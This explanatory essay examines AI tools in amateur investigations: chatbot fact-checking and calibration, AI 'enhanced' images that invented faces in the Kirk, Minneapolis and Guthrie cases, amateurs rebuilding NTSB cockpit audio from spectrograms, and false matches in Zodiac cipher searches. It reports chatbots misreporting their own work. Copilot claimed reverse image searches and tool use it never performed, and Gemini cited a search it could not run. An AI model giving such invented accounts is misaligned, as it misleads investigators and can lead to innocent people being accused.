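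The audit also compared chatbots with ordinary search by how often a user would see nothing that challenged the false story, which is a looser measure. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. Chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links.

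This test is the best evidence that AI tools are accurate, but every story in it was false. That matters for accusations, because a chatbot that replied "there is no evidence for this" to everything would have scored close to 100%. NewsGuard had also already written fact-checks of all 15 stories, and no fact-check exists an hour after a shooting. Earlier research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools give more false information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The language of the question also matters. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

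Sources also matter when AI models check political claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarizes a study that asked 15 models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had given to more than 6,000 political claims. There were six possible ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled on their own but did better when given selected evidence.

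People on X ask Grok about true posts as well as false ones. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 for Grok to check a post. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts they analyzed and judged 51.4% of those true. A tool that called every post false would therefore do badly on these requests, even if it did well in the NPR audit.

It is harder to say how many of Grok's verdicts were right. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right, about one in six of the posts that Grok called true would be false. But Perplexity also makes mistakes, and because both tools search the web, they may agree on a wrong verdict after finding the same inaccurate page.

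Human fact-checkers are a better standard, but they also disagree with one another. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, the model Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. So Grok may have agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would, though that isn't very often.

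Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that reading a chatbot's fact-check improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. If people trust a chatbot's verdicts that much, wrong ones probably mislead them too. Few other corrections are available. Only 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied carried a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate together, and *Asking Grok* (2026) found a similarly small overlap. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* concludes that Grok may be right more often than wrong overall, but strongly advises against trusting any single verdict it gives on fast-moving news or pictures of a conflict.

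### Confidence and reasons

An investigator usually has one answer to judge and can't tell from a tool's average accuracy whether that answer is right. The tool's stated confidence could help if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. In an invented example, a tool gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 28 are right. Its confidence is 10 points too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second, so the average gap is 10 points, even though its overall confidence of 78% is close to its overall accuracy of 76%. Someone who names a suspect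 only when the tool is 90% confident would be wrong one time in five, twice as often as that confidence implies.

None of the larger tests described above measured calibration in this way, but they contain some evidence about it. The Tow Center found that chatbots often hedged correct answers with words such as "likely" and sometimes gave wrong answers with full confidence. Turning on a "deep research" mode made them decline less often, but the additional answers were not necessarily correct. Wack and Warren found that Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it responded to, although it gave a mixed verdict on another 20%.

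The way researchers score tests may encourage guessing. Mao and colleagues let models answer "I do not know", but gave points for any guess and none for that answer. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 declined often and ranked near the bottom. In one set of 80 locations, they averaged 4,324 and 4,419 points on those they attempted, more than GPT-5.4, which attempted all 80. They may have attempted only the easier ones, but an investigator would want a tool to do that. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, largely because they often declined to answer. Refusing to discuss a politically sensitive topic is a failure, but a test that counts only debunkings would also penalize a tool for refusing to say who committed a murder, which is often the best response.

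A tool that is 76% accurate and reports 76% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help investigators tell right answers from wrong ones. A tool that is well calibrated on Street View images may also be poorly calibrated on a shaky video from the scene of an attack.

An answer is more useful to an investigator when it comes with reasons, because the investigator can check them. Talreja and colleagues had their three expert GeoGuessr players write down the clues behind their guesses, such as the shape of a roadside post or the color of the soil. They scored each model's explanation by how well its points matched an expert's. The experts averaged about 57 out of 100 when scored against one another, since two people can recognize the same place by different clues. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. An LLM that knew the location but never saw the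 picture scored 18, and the small models that people can run themselves scored 22 to 29.

The models tended to state a conclusion first and then justify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a roadside post as definitive evidence that a road was in Germany, when it was in Czechia. It correctly placed another picture in Ukraine but cited a Google Maps search, which it had no tool to run. In the worst case, from the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot reported that it had extracted a photo's metadata, run three reverse image searches, used Bellingcat's shadow analysis tool and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, but the photo was of an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot's list of methods resembled a careful investigator's, as Bing's did in 2023.

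Invented reasons are worse than none if the reader uses them to decide whether to believe the answer. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and a reader who checks its reasons rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Of every 100 answers, the reader accepts 81 right ones and two wrong ones, so an accepted answer is about 98% likely to be right. If the reasons look equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, an accepted answer is still only 90% likely to be right, but the reader will probably feel more certain of it than before checking.

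Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine of the individual claims in Google's AI Overviews, NPR reported, although only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, while 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 10% gave no evidence.

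Defenders of the tools could reply that people often can't explain their judgments either, and that an unexplained answer from a tool that is right 95% of the time is better than a well-argued one from a person who is right 80% of the time. This is correct for deciding where to look next, because a wrong suggestion does little harm.

Accusing someone is different, partly because the 95% comes from test cases that may not resemble the case at hand. The investigator also can't count an unexplained answer as corroboration, since the tool may have taken it from the same posts. And the accused needs the reasons so that he can dispute them. If an investigator places him at the scene based on a sign in the background of a video, he can show that the sign is in another town, but he has no specific claim to disprove when the accusation rests only on a model's answer.

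## When AI recovers evidence and when it invents it

A chatbot that places a photo in the wrong town has misread clues in the photo. But people also ask AI tools for things that a photo or recording may not contain, such as the face of a man in a ski mask. An investigator can test a request by asking whether the source would be different if the answer were different. If a shop sign had said "bakery" instead of "pharmacy", the photo would have looked different, so software that reads the sign is recovering evidence. If another man had worn the ski mask, the footage would have looked almost the same, so no tool, however good, can recover the wearer's face from it.

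Sometimes a photo or video contains detail that nobody can see. A face in deep shadow may differ from its background by only two or three levels of brightness, and software can make the face visible by stretching those differences. Software can also recover detail by combining several frames of a shaky video, since each frame records the scene from a slightly different position. Both techniques are older than image generators, and neither adds anything that the camera didn't capture.

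### Why many faces fit one blurred picture

A grayscale photo stores a brightness for each pixel, usually one of 256 levels. When software shrinks a photo to half its width and height, it replaces each square of four pixels with one pixel of their average brightness. Four pixels with levels of 40, 160, 160 and 40 average 100, as do four with levels of 160, 40, 40 and 160, and four that are all 100. In the full photo these squares might show a scar, a crease and smooth skin, but in the small photo they are identical. There are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill a square of four pixels and only 256 levels for the pixel that replaces it, so on average about 17 million different squares shrink to the same pixel.

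A distant security camera may capture a face at only 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 in all. A sharp portrait of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384, so software that enlarges the face to that size has to produce 64 pixels from each one it receives. Nearly all the possible results would look like static, but a great many would look like faces with different noses and jaws, and each of those faces would shrink to exactly the same 256 pixels.

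An image generator has to pick one of them. The chance that a particular face is the right one is proportional to the chance that this face would produce the blurred picture, multiplied by how common such faces are:

P(face | blurred picture) ∝ P(blurred picture | face) × P(face)

Every face that shrinks exactly to the blurred picture matches it equally well. The candidates therefore differ only in how likely each face is to begin with, which a generator estimates from its training images. It tends to return a typical face with roughly the right shape and coloring, with added detail that comes from other people's photos. A second request may produce a different face.

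One way to check an AI-enlarged image of a face is to shrink it back to the original size and compare the two. If they don't match, the generator has changed something the camera recorded. Even if they match, the face may be wrong, because a huge number of other faces would match too.

A blurred picture can be enough to identify something when there are few possible answers. A digit on a license plate has ten candidates, so an investigator can blur all ten and see which best matches the picture. Singling out a digit takes fewer than four yes-or-no facts, while singling out one of eight billion people takes about 33, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. A blurred face can still rule people out, and a friend who knows the person's clothes and posture may recognize them from the picture. Police therefore have good reason to publish blurry pictures unaltered.

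### The altered FBI photo in the Kirk case

On September 11, 2025, the day after the shooting of Charlie Kirk, the FBI released pictures of a "person of interest" from a stairwell security camera. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes how several X users asked Grok to enhance them and got pictures of a different man. One user who asked for better quality got a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, then the president of Venezuela. Grok also changed details that the camera had recorded. It altered the shape of the sunglasses and replaced the American flag and what appeared to be an eagle on the man's shirt with a white patch of random shapes. An acquaintance might have recognized the shirt, so the "enhanced" version was worse than the original even as a picture of his clothes.

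The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of these pictures, with Grok's watermark on it, as a "Much clearer image of the suspect". A sergeant later said the sheriff himself had posted it "in an attempt to be helpful", according to *Computer, Enhance*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age. The office then edited its post to say the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, and described it as "denoised at a minimum". Denoising usually means removing speckle, and Grok had changed the picture far more than that.

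On September 12, authorities released the mugshot of Tyler Robinson, whom they accuse of the killing. TikTok and X users put it next to a Grok picture and listed differences in the chin, mouth and nose. They concluded that the police might have arrested the wrong man, but the faces differed because Grok had invented one of them. Comparing the mugshot with the FBI's original would have exposed the mistake, but someone watching a TikTok video sees only the pictures in it. The Grok pictures are not evidence for or against Robinson's guilt, which is for the courts to decide.

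### A face and a name in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, on a street in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the bystanders' videos. Within hours, people had run stills from the videos through AI tools, apparently mostly Grok, and pictures of an unmasked man were circulating on X, Facebook, TikTok and several other platforms. The mask left his eyes and the outline of his head visible, and the software made up the rest. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said that AI can't determine a person's identity when more than half of the face is hidden.

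The pictures spread with a name, Steve Grove. The Present Age says it isn't clear where the name came from, so a person rather than a chatbot may have supplied it. The publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune has that name but had nothing to do with the shooting. His newspaper had to issue a statement denouncing a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". Threats also filled the Facebook page of Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He told the Springfield Daily Citizen that he never goes by "Steve", doesn't live in Minnesota and has 20 inches of hair. The people threatening him had probably searched for the name without comparing him with any picture, real or invented. The AI Incident Database lists the case as one in which a fake image contributed to the harassment of at least two unconnected men.

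A false name can spread without a picture, so it is hard to say how much the AI image contributed. But a face beside a name makes it look as if someone has identified the person, and people who doubted the name may have taken the face as support for it. A Threads user posted one of the AI images with the words "Let's get his address", and thousands of people liked the post. Star Tribune reporters used court records to identify the agent as Jonathan Ross.

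AI enhancement can also invent events. On January 24 a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in the same city. A Facebook video that claimed to show an officer accidentally firing Pretti's gun got 45 million views. Its creator had labeled it "AI enhanced", but the software had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks that are not in the original footage. A viewer who took "enhanced" to mean "sharpened" would have counted the flash as evidence of who fired first. Senator Dick Durbin displayed another altered image on the Senate floor, in which one officer had no head. The fakes also made it easier for people to dismiss the genuine bystander videos as AI.

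### The masked figure at Nancy Guthrie's door

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the television host Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home outside Tucson, Arizona, after dinner with relatives on January 31, 2026. On February 10 the FBI, which then had no suspects, released doorbell-camera footage of an armed figure in a ski mask at her front door. It presumably hoped someone would recognize the person's build, backpack or walk.

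Gizmodo's *World's Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* (2026) describes what X users did with the footage. Matt Wallace, who is known for spreading misinformation, told Grok to remove the kidnapper's mask and posted the resulting face with the comment "Better than nothing". Another user asked Grok to put a keffiyeh on the figure, and it did. Others wanted close-ups, and one complained that the FBI hadn't colorized the video. Software would have to guess the colors, just as Grok guessed the face, since a black-and-white pixel holds one number and a color pixel needs three.

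The footage narrows the search a little. Suppose it shows a man whose height and build are each shared by one man in four. In an area of a million people, that leaves about 31,000 candidates. The face Grok generated can't reduce that number, because Grok had only the same footage.

Wallace's comment also omits the risk that the invented face can hide the right person. Someone who recognizes the backpack and the walk in the original footage might call the FBI. But if she has also seen an invented face that doesn't match the man she has in mind, she may decide she was mistaken and never call.

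Police have long published drawings of suspects, but a sketch artist draws what a witness remembers. Similarly, an artist who makes a forensic portrait of an unidentified body, like the one that Carl Koppelman compared with a photo of Tammy Alexander, has evidence of what the dead person looked like. If a witness had seen the man at Guthrie's door without his mask, an image generator could reasonably have helped to draw him from her description, because the new information would have come from her.

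### Rebuilding the cockpit audio of UPS flight 2976

In May 2026 amateurs tried to recover the voices of dead pilots from a picture, which sounds just as impossible, and largely succeeded. UPS flight 2976, a cargo plane, crashed on November 4, 2025, after an engine separated from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes, opened a hearing on May 19 and published the docket, the public file of evidence for the investigation. The docket's thousands of pages included a transcript of the cockpit voice recorder but not the audio, which federal law forbids the agency to release.

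One PDF showed spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The recorder had picked up a high-pitched ringing that began just after the plane's nose lifted, and investigators couldn't identify it. Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF* explains that engineers recorded sounds in another MD-11 and compared the spectrograms to look for a match. The NTSB had released this kind of analysis at least two decades earlier. Its *Group Chairman's Sound Spectrum Study* (2002) was a public exhibit in the investigation of American Airlines Flight 587.

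On May 20 Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes YouTube videos, posted that someone could probably reconstruct a lot of audio from the image. Some of his followers tried, including John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines. "I know nothing about audio," he told NPR in *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. He reconstructed the audio in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He kept his version offline, but others posted theirs. Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots killed* also mentions an X user, possibly McElhone, who needed ten minutes with OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

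### How a picture turns back into sound

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples, taken thousands of times per second. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the list into overlapping stretches, each a few hundredths of a second long, and works out which steady tones would add up to each stretch. Every tone has a frequency, a strength and a phase, which is where in its cycle the tone starts. The spectrogram shows time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and strength as brightness or color, but it leaves out the phases.

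Keeping the strength of each frequency in a recording but not its phase, or position in its cycle, loses information. Two equally strong tones of the same frequency make a tone twice as strong if they are in step, and silence if they are half a cycle apart. Someone who had only the frequency strengths from a single stretch of audio couldn't work out the waveform.

The overlap between stretches makes up for most of this. Each moment of sound falls into several stretches, so the phases in one have to be compatible with the phases in the next. Suppose a recording has 16,000 samples a second, and the software takes stretches of 512 samples and starts a new one every 128. These are common settings, though the NTSB's may have differed. Each second then has 125 stretches, each with a strength for 257 frequencies, which gives about 32,000 known numbers for 16,000 unknown ones. The blurred face had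 one known number for every 64 unknown ones. Having more known numbers than unknown ones doesn't guarantee a single solution, but some of the remaining ambiguity is inaudible. For instance, turning the whole waveform upside down leaves the spectrogram unchanged and sounds the same.

The standard way to estimate the phases is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published in 1984:

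1. Combine the known strengths with random phases and convert the result into sound.
2. Compute the spectrogram of that sound. Because the random phases clash where the stretches overlap, its strengths differ from the known ones.
3. Keep the new phases, throw away the new strengths and put the known ones back.
4. Convert to sound again and repeat, often dozens of times, until little changes.

The mismatch with the known strengths never grows from one round to the next. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, part of a textbook on speech processing, plays an original recording next to a reconstructed one and describes the distortion as fairly easy to hear but the overall quality as good. That demonstration starts with the exact strengths, whereas the amateurs had to read them off the colors of a picture, so their audio must have been rougher.

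The picture still held plenty of detail. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted the NTSB's study as placing the ringing at about 6.35 kilohertz, so the image must have covered frequencies at least that high. People understand one another on traditional phone lines, which carry nothing above about 3.4 kilohertz. Manley's post referred to "megabytes of data" in the image, far more than the 46 or so kilobytes needed for 30 seconds of a mobile phone call of ordinary quality, though file size is a crude measure of how much a picture contains.

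### How faithful the audio was

Reports disagreed on what the amateurs had made. Godlewski, in *NTSB*, an article for the aviation magazine FLYING, wrote that people had reconstructed the audio from the published images. But the headline calls the recordings "fabricated", and a photo caption says people had used AI to "animate the crash transcripts", which would mean that software had read the words aloud in made-up voices. The confusion probably arose in part because somebody had also used the transcript to re-enact the crash in a flight simulator, as Claburn (2026) noted in *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation*.

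The clip's contents strongly suggest that its audio came from the image, not from someone voicing a transcript. CNN's Skores, in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, described background noise and echoes over the last 30 seconds of the flight, followed by the NTSB's test recordings from the other aircraft. Someone voicing a transcript would have had no reason to add those tests, but software converting the whole image would have included them automatically. The NTSB had good reason to call the audio fake if it was, but its *Docket Status* instead acknowledges that people had been able to "reconstruct approximations" of it.

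"Approximations" seems the right word. The rhythm, pitch and words should have survived, since they depend mainly on which frequencies are strong at each moment. Voices probably sounded hollow or metallic, and quiet sounds may have vanished or blurred together. Anyone can partly check a posted clip by comparing its spectrogram with the NTSB's picture. This is a far stricter check than shrinking an enhanced face back to its original size, because a clip with different words would fail it. A full check would need the original recording, which only the investigators can hear. Versions later cleaned up with speech-enhancing AI deserve less trust, because that software can fill gaps with typical speech, as an image generator does with faces.

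AI's part in the recovery was small. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, blamed "emerging technology", but Claburn replied that the technique was at least 42 years old. McElhone agreed that someone could have written the code by hand, only much more slowly. AI made the recovery possible for people without specialist audio skills. Audio specialists could probably have rebuilt cockpit sound from published spectrograms for decades, but the agency said that nobody there knew it was possible, and the few outsiders who could do it apparently didn't try.

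### The cost of recovering something real

In one respect, the clip's accuracy made it more harmful than a tasteless fake would have been, because it let strangers hear three people roughly as they sounded half a minute before they died. Homendy called the posts "disgusting" and urged X and Reddit to take them down, citing the families' "time of tremendous loss".

The ban on releasing such audio goes back to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines flight 1141, whose crew had joked about the flight attendants' dating habits shortly before takeoff. The recording's release embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress responded with a law. U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114* says that the board may not publicly disclose "any part" of a cockpit recording, but lets it publish transcripts. The law restricts the board, not the public, so the amateurs don't seem to have broken this rule.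 It may be less clear whether the board complied, since an image that anyone can turn back into speech in ten minutes looks a lot like part of a recording.

The audio had some benefits. Manley thought the pilots sounded much calmer, and therefore more professional, than the transcript had suggested. Some relatives might be glad to know that, though they had no say in whether millions of strangers would hear the audio too. It could also have helped with the ringing, because a mechanic who has worked on MD-11s might recognize a sound he couldn't identify from a picture. But investigators still hadn't identified the ringing by the end of May. Manley regretted speculating in public and said he could have just notified the NTSB.

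The public also lost access to files that had nothing to do with the crash. On May 21, according to Ars Technica's *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots' voices* (2026), the agency suspended its entire online docket system, which covers thousands of investigations, while it looked for other images that could reveal audio. By May 30 it had restored most of the dockets, including the one for flight 2976, with 41 still under review at the last reported count. The agency may also publish less detailed spectrograms, or none, which would give outside experts less to work with when investigators can't identify a sound.

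## Why a larger search produces more wrong suspects

Even a perfectly recovered face or voice is only a description, and an investigator still has to find the person it describes. Showing a clue to a million readers makes it more likely that someone will recognize it, but comparing it with a million candidates also makes it more likely that an innocent person will fit.

Suppose one person in 10,000 fits a description, and an investigator searches a million people, including the right one. About 100 innocent people will also fit, so each person who fits has a 1 in 101 chance of being the right one, or about 1%. Many people would say 99.99%, because the description fits so few, but that is the chance that a randomly chosen innocent person doesn't fit. The search selects suspects because they fit, not at random.

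If a second fact is equally rare and unrelated to the first, only one in 10,000 of those 100 innocent people should match it. The expected number of innocent people who fit both facts is then 0.01, so someone who fits both is the right person about 99% of the time. In general, if a search covers N innocent people and a fraction p of them fit, a match is right with probability 1 / (1 + N × p).

| People searched | Rare facts matched | Innocent people who fit | Chance that a match is right |
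|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | One | 100 | 1% |
| 1 million | Two | 0.01 | 99% |
| 300 million | One | 30,000 | 0.003% |
| 300 million | Two | 3 | 25% |
| 300 million | Three | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

A match on two facts that is almost conclusive in a large city is therefore more likely to be wrong than right in a search of 300 million people, somewhat less than the US population.

These figures hold only if the facts are independent and the right person is in the pool. If one in ten of the people who match the first fact also match the second, ten innocent people remain out of the 100, and a match is right only 9% of the time. If the right person isn't in the pool, every match is false, however rare the facts are.

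### The cipher that three amateurs solved

Two amateur solutions to the Zodiac killer's ciphers show the difference between having enough evidence for a large search and having too little. The Zodiac murdered at least five people in northern California in 1968 and 1969, and nobody has identified him. *Zodiac Killer suspects*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that the San Francisco police had investigated about 2,500 suspects. At most one of them was the killer, so the rest were innocent.

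The Zodiac Killer mailed four ciphers to newspapers. Donald and Bettye Harden, a couple who liked puzzles, solved the first, of 408 symbols, about a week after he sent it. In it he boasted about killing but gave no name. The second, a 340-symbol cipher known as Z340, went unsolved for 51 years. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke broke it in 2020 and describe how in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024).

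In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always becomes the same symbol, and the key lists which symbol stands for which letter. The Zodiac gave common letters several symbols each, so that counting symbols wouldn't reveal the E's. In Z340 he also wrote the letters out of order, so the solvers needed both the key and the order.

The codebreakers got a hint about the order in which to read Z340 by counting repeated pairs of neighboring symbols, since English repeats pairs such as "th". The mathematician Blake writes in Wolfram's *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* that Z340 as written has 25 such repeats, while random shuffles of it average about 20 and test ciphers of the same kind average about 35. Reading Z340 in steps of one row down and two columns across, like a knight in chess, gives 37. Users of an online forum had already noticed a closely related pattern.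 But arguments on the forums were burying useful observations, so Oranchak began collecting them on a web page in 2012, according to 404 Media.

The three tested about 650,000 ways of reordering the symbols, partly on a university computing cluster. For each one, a program started with a random key, made small changes and kept those that made the text look more like English. The search needed letter statistics and a lot of computing but no LLM. One ordering produced a few readable fragments, including "TRYING TO CATCH ME" and "THE GAS CHAMBER". When Oranchak fixed those phrases in place, the software found a readable solution for the first nine of the 20 rows.

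At that point the result could still have been a coincidence, because the program had searched so many keys and orderings. Oranchak then applied the same key to the last two rows, which the search hadn't used to find it, and got English again, apart from some reversed words. A wrong key would have produced gibberish there. The middle rows needed more adjustment, because the Zodiac seems to have made a mistake in them. The team sent its solution to the FBI on December 5, 2020, and the FBI confirmed it a week later.

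### How much text a key needs

The amount of text needed to prove a key depends on how many keys the solver could have tried. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the candidates are possible keys instead of people. Each additional letter that makes sense is another fact that a wrong key would probably fail to match.

A simple substitution cipher has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 keys, or about 2^88. If all 26 letters were equally likely, identifying one would take about 4.7 yes-or-no questions, or 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that identifying a letter in ordinary text takes only about 1.5 bits. The difference, 3.2 bits, measures how much each letter of the message helps rule out wrong keys. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters. Below this length, called the unicity distance, several keys are likely to give sensible text, and above it probably only the right one does.

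Z340 used more than 60 different symbols, any of which could stand for any of 26 letters, so it has about 2^300 keys. The 650,000 orderings multiply that by about 2^19, for a total of about 2^319 candidates. Dividing 319 by 3.2 gives a limit of about 100 letters, and Oranchak and colleagues put it at no more than 152. Z340 is 340 symbols long, well over both figures, so the solvers had enough text to eliminate all but one candidate despite the size of the search.

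### Thirteen symbols and 71 million names

On April 20, 1970, the Zodiac sent a letter that said "My name is" followed by 13 symbols, now known as Z13. In December 2025 Alex Baber, a self-taught codebreaker who runs Cold Case Consultants of America, said the symbols spell Marvin Merrill, an alias of Marvin Margolis, who died in 1993. Margolis had been a Navy medic in World War II and had briefly lived with Elizabeth Short, the "Black Dahlia", whose 1947 murder in Los Angeles is also unsolved. He was one of 22 suspects in her murder, but no court convicted him in either case. Baber says Margolis was the killer in both cases and called this "irrefutable", according to A&E's *Are the Zodiac Killer and the Black Dahlia's Killer the Same Person?* (2026). One of Margolis's sons told the Daily Mail that there was "no way" his father had done it.

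Baber says he began by using AI to produce 71 million candidate names. He says he eliminated 94% because they didn't belong to real people, then checked the rest against records and witness descriptions, narrowing them to about 7,000, then 184, 35, 14 and finally one.

Foxon confirms in *On the 32-Character Zodiac Cipher* that Z13 has 13 characters and eight different symbols. The characters appear below with the proposed name underneath. The fourth symbol is the Zodiac's crosshairs, ⑧ is an 8 in a circle, and ⊥ looks like an upside-down T.

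| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | A | E | N | ⊕ | ⑧ | K | ⑧ | M | ⑧ | ⊥ | N | A | M |
| Name | M | A | R | V | I | N | M | E | R | R | I | L | L |

If each symbol always stands for the same letter, letters 1 and 12 of the name must match, as must 3 and 11, 8 and 13, and all three of 5, 7 and 9. The name Marvin Merrill breaks all four rules, while Alfred E. Neuman, the mascot of Mad magazine, breaks only one.

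Hodel (2026), in *Z13 Reality Check*, treats this failure as the central flaw in the claim. Steve Hodel is a retired Los Angeles detective who has long argued that his own father committed both sets of crimes, so he has a rival theory to protect. His test is correct for a simple substitution, but Baber doesn't claim that Z13 is one. Baber also changes the order, as the Zodiac did in Z340. He writes the first six symbols in one row and the other seven backward in a second row, with a blank at the end of the first, which gives seven columns. He then puts the columns in the order 3, 4, 5, 7, 2, 1, 6:

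| Original column | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | N | ⊕ | ⑧ | blank | E | A | K |
| Becomes | M | A | R | | V | I | N |
| Second row | N | ⊥ | ⑧ | ⑧ | A | M | M |
| Becomes | M | E | R | R | I | L | L |

This works. Every symbol stands for one letter throughout, so the name really is a possible solution.

### How many other names would fit

Two letters picked at random from English text are the same about 6.6% of the time, and three are the same about 0.54% of the time. The probability that a random string has Z13's three matching pairs and its matching triple is therefore about 0.066^3 × 0.0054, or one in 640,000. The eight symbols also have to stand for eight different letters, which happens perhaps one time in 16. The combined probability is about one in ten million, so roughly seven of the 71 million names should fit Z13 as written.

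Seven columns can go in 5,040 orders, about 4,300 of which give distinct results. Allowing all of them raises the expected number of candidate names that fit from seven to about 30,000. If 6% of the candidates were real people's names, as Baber says, about 1,800 real names would fit. Names aren't random strings of English letters, so these estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, but not by enough to leave only one name.

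Oranchak counted the names directly in his video *Zodiac and Black Dahlia SOLVED! By Sherlock or Charlatan?* (2026). He had found close to 80,000 using Baber's steps, including Joseph Johnson and Robert Bennett. Those two names work only if two symbols can stand for the same letter, as in the Zodiac's solved ciphers but not in Baber's key. Under that looser rule, the estimate above would be closer to half a million.

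A name that emerges from two layers of encryption is less remarkable than one that emerges from a single layer, though Baber argues the opposite. Each ordering the solver is willing to try enlarges the pool of possible solutions. The extra layer raises the unicity distance from about 28 letters to about 31, and Z13 has only 13.

Narrowing the pool to one name doesn't show that it's the right one either, since an investigator can keep adding filters until only one is left. One filter in the published analysis rejected surnames if fewer than 10% of people with them are white, because survivors had described a white man. This is a reasonable way to rank leads, but it could have excluded the killer. The Zodiac might also have used a false name, misspelled his own or not put a name in the cipher at all. The Hardens' solution included the line "I will not give you my name".

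### The case for the solution

Three former employees of the US National Security Agency, Ed Giorgio, Patrick Henry and Rich Wisniewski, reviewed Baber's work and found it compelling. Giorgio, who had been the agency's chief codebreaker, told the Los Angeles Times that the probability of any other answer was "orders of magnitude smaller". Two retired Los Angeles homicide detectives also consider the cases solved.

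The reviewers' best argument is Giorgio's correct point that a short cipher can be solvable when the solver knows something else about the answer. If a codebreaker had a list of 22 suspects, fixed the method in advance and found that one name fitted Z13, the match would be good evidence. By the estimates above, a given 13-letter name has about one chance in 2,300 of fitting Baber's grid in some column order, so the chance that any of the 22 would fit by luck is at most about 1%.

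That 1% figure is too low if the solver could have changed the method or the list of suspects. Margolis's real name has 14 letters, so only his alias could fit. Oranchak's video describes eight versions of the grid that look equally natural, and allowing any of them raises the chance to about 8%. If the solver would have accepted a suspect from any notorious case, the list is far longer than 22. If 2,500 suspects each had one 13-letter version of their name, about one would fit by chance.

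Much therefore depends on whether Baber reached Margolis through the cipher or already had him in mind. Baber says the cipher came first. Oranchak says Baber was interested in Margolis as early as 2019 and was clipping newspaper articles about him in 2021. Elon Green, a crime author, argued in Defector's *Michael Connelly Should Stick To Fake Crime* that Baber and the novelist Michael Connelly, whose podcast promoted the theory, had reached a conclusion and then looked for an explanation. An early interest in Margolis doesn't prove Green's claim, but it would make the name's appearance on a list of 22 suspects unsurprising.

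The reviewers were most struck by a keyword derived from the victim's first name, Elizabeth. Codebreaking manuals describe choosing a column order by writing a word above the columns and taking the columns in alphabetical order of their letters. Dropping the first E and the Z from Elizabeth leaves LIABETH. Numbering these letters 1 to 7 and sorting them alphabetically gives 3, 4, 5, 7, 2, 1, 6, which is Baber's order.

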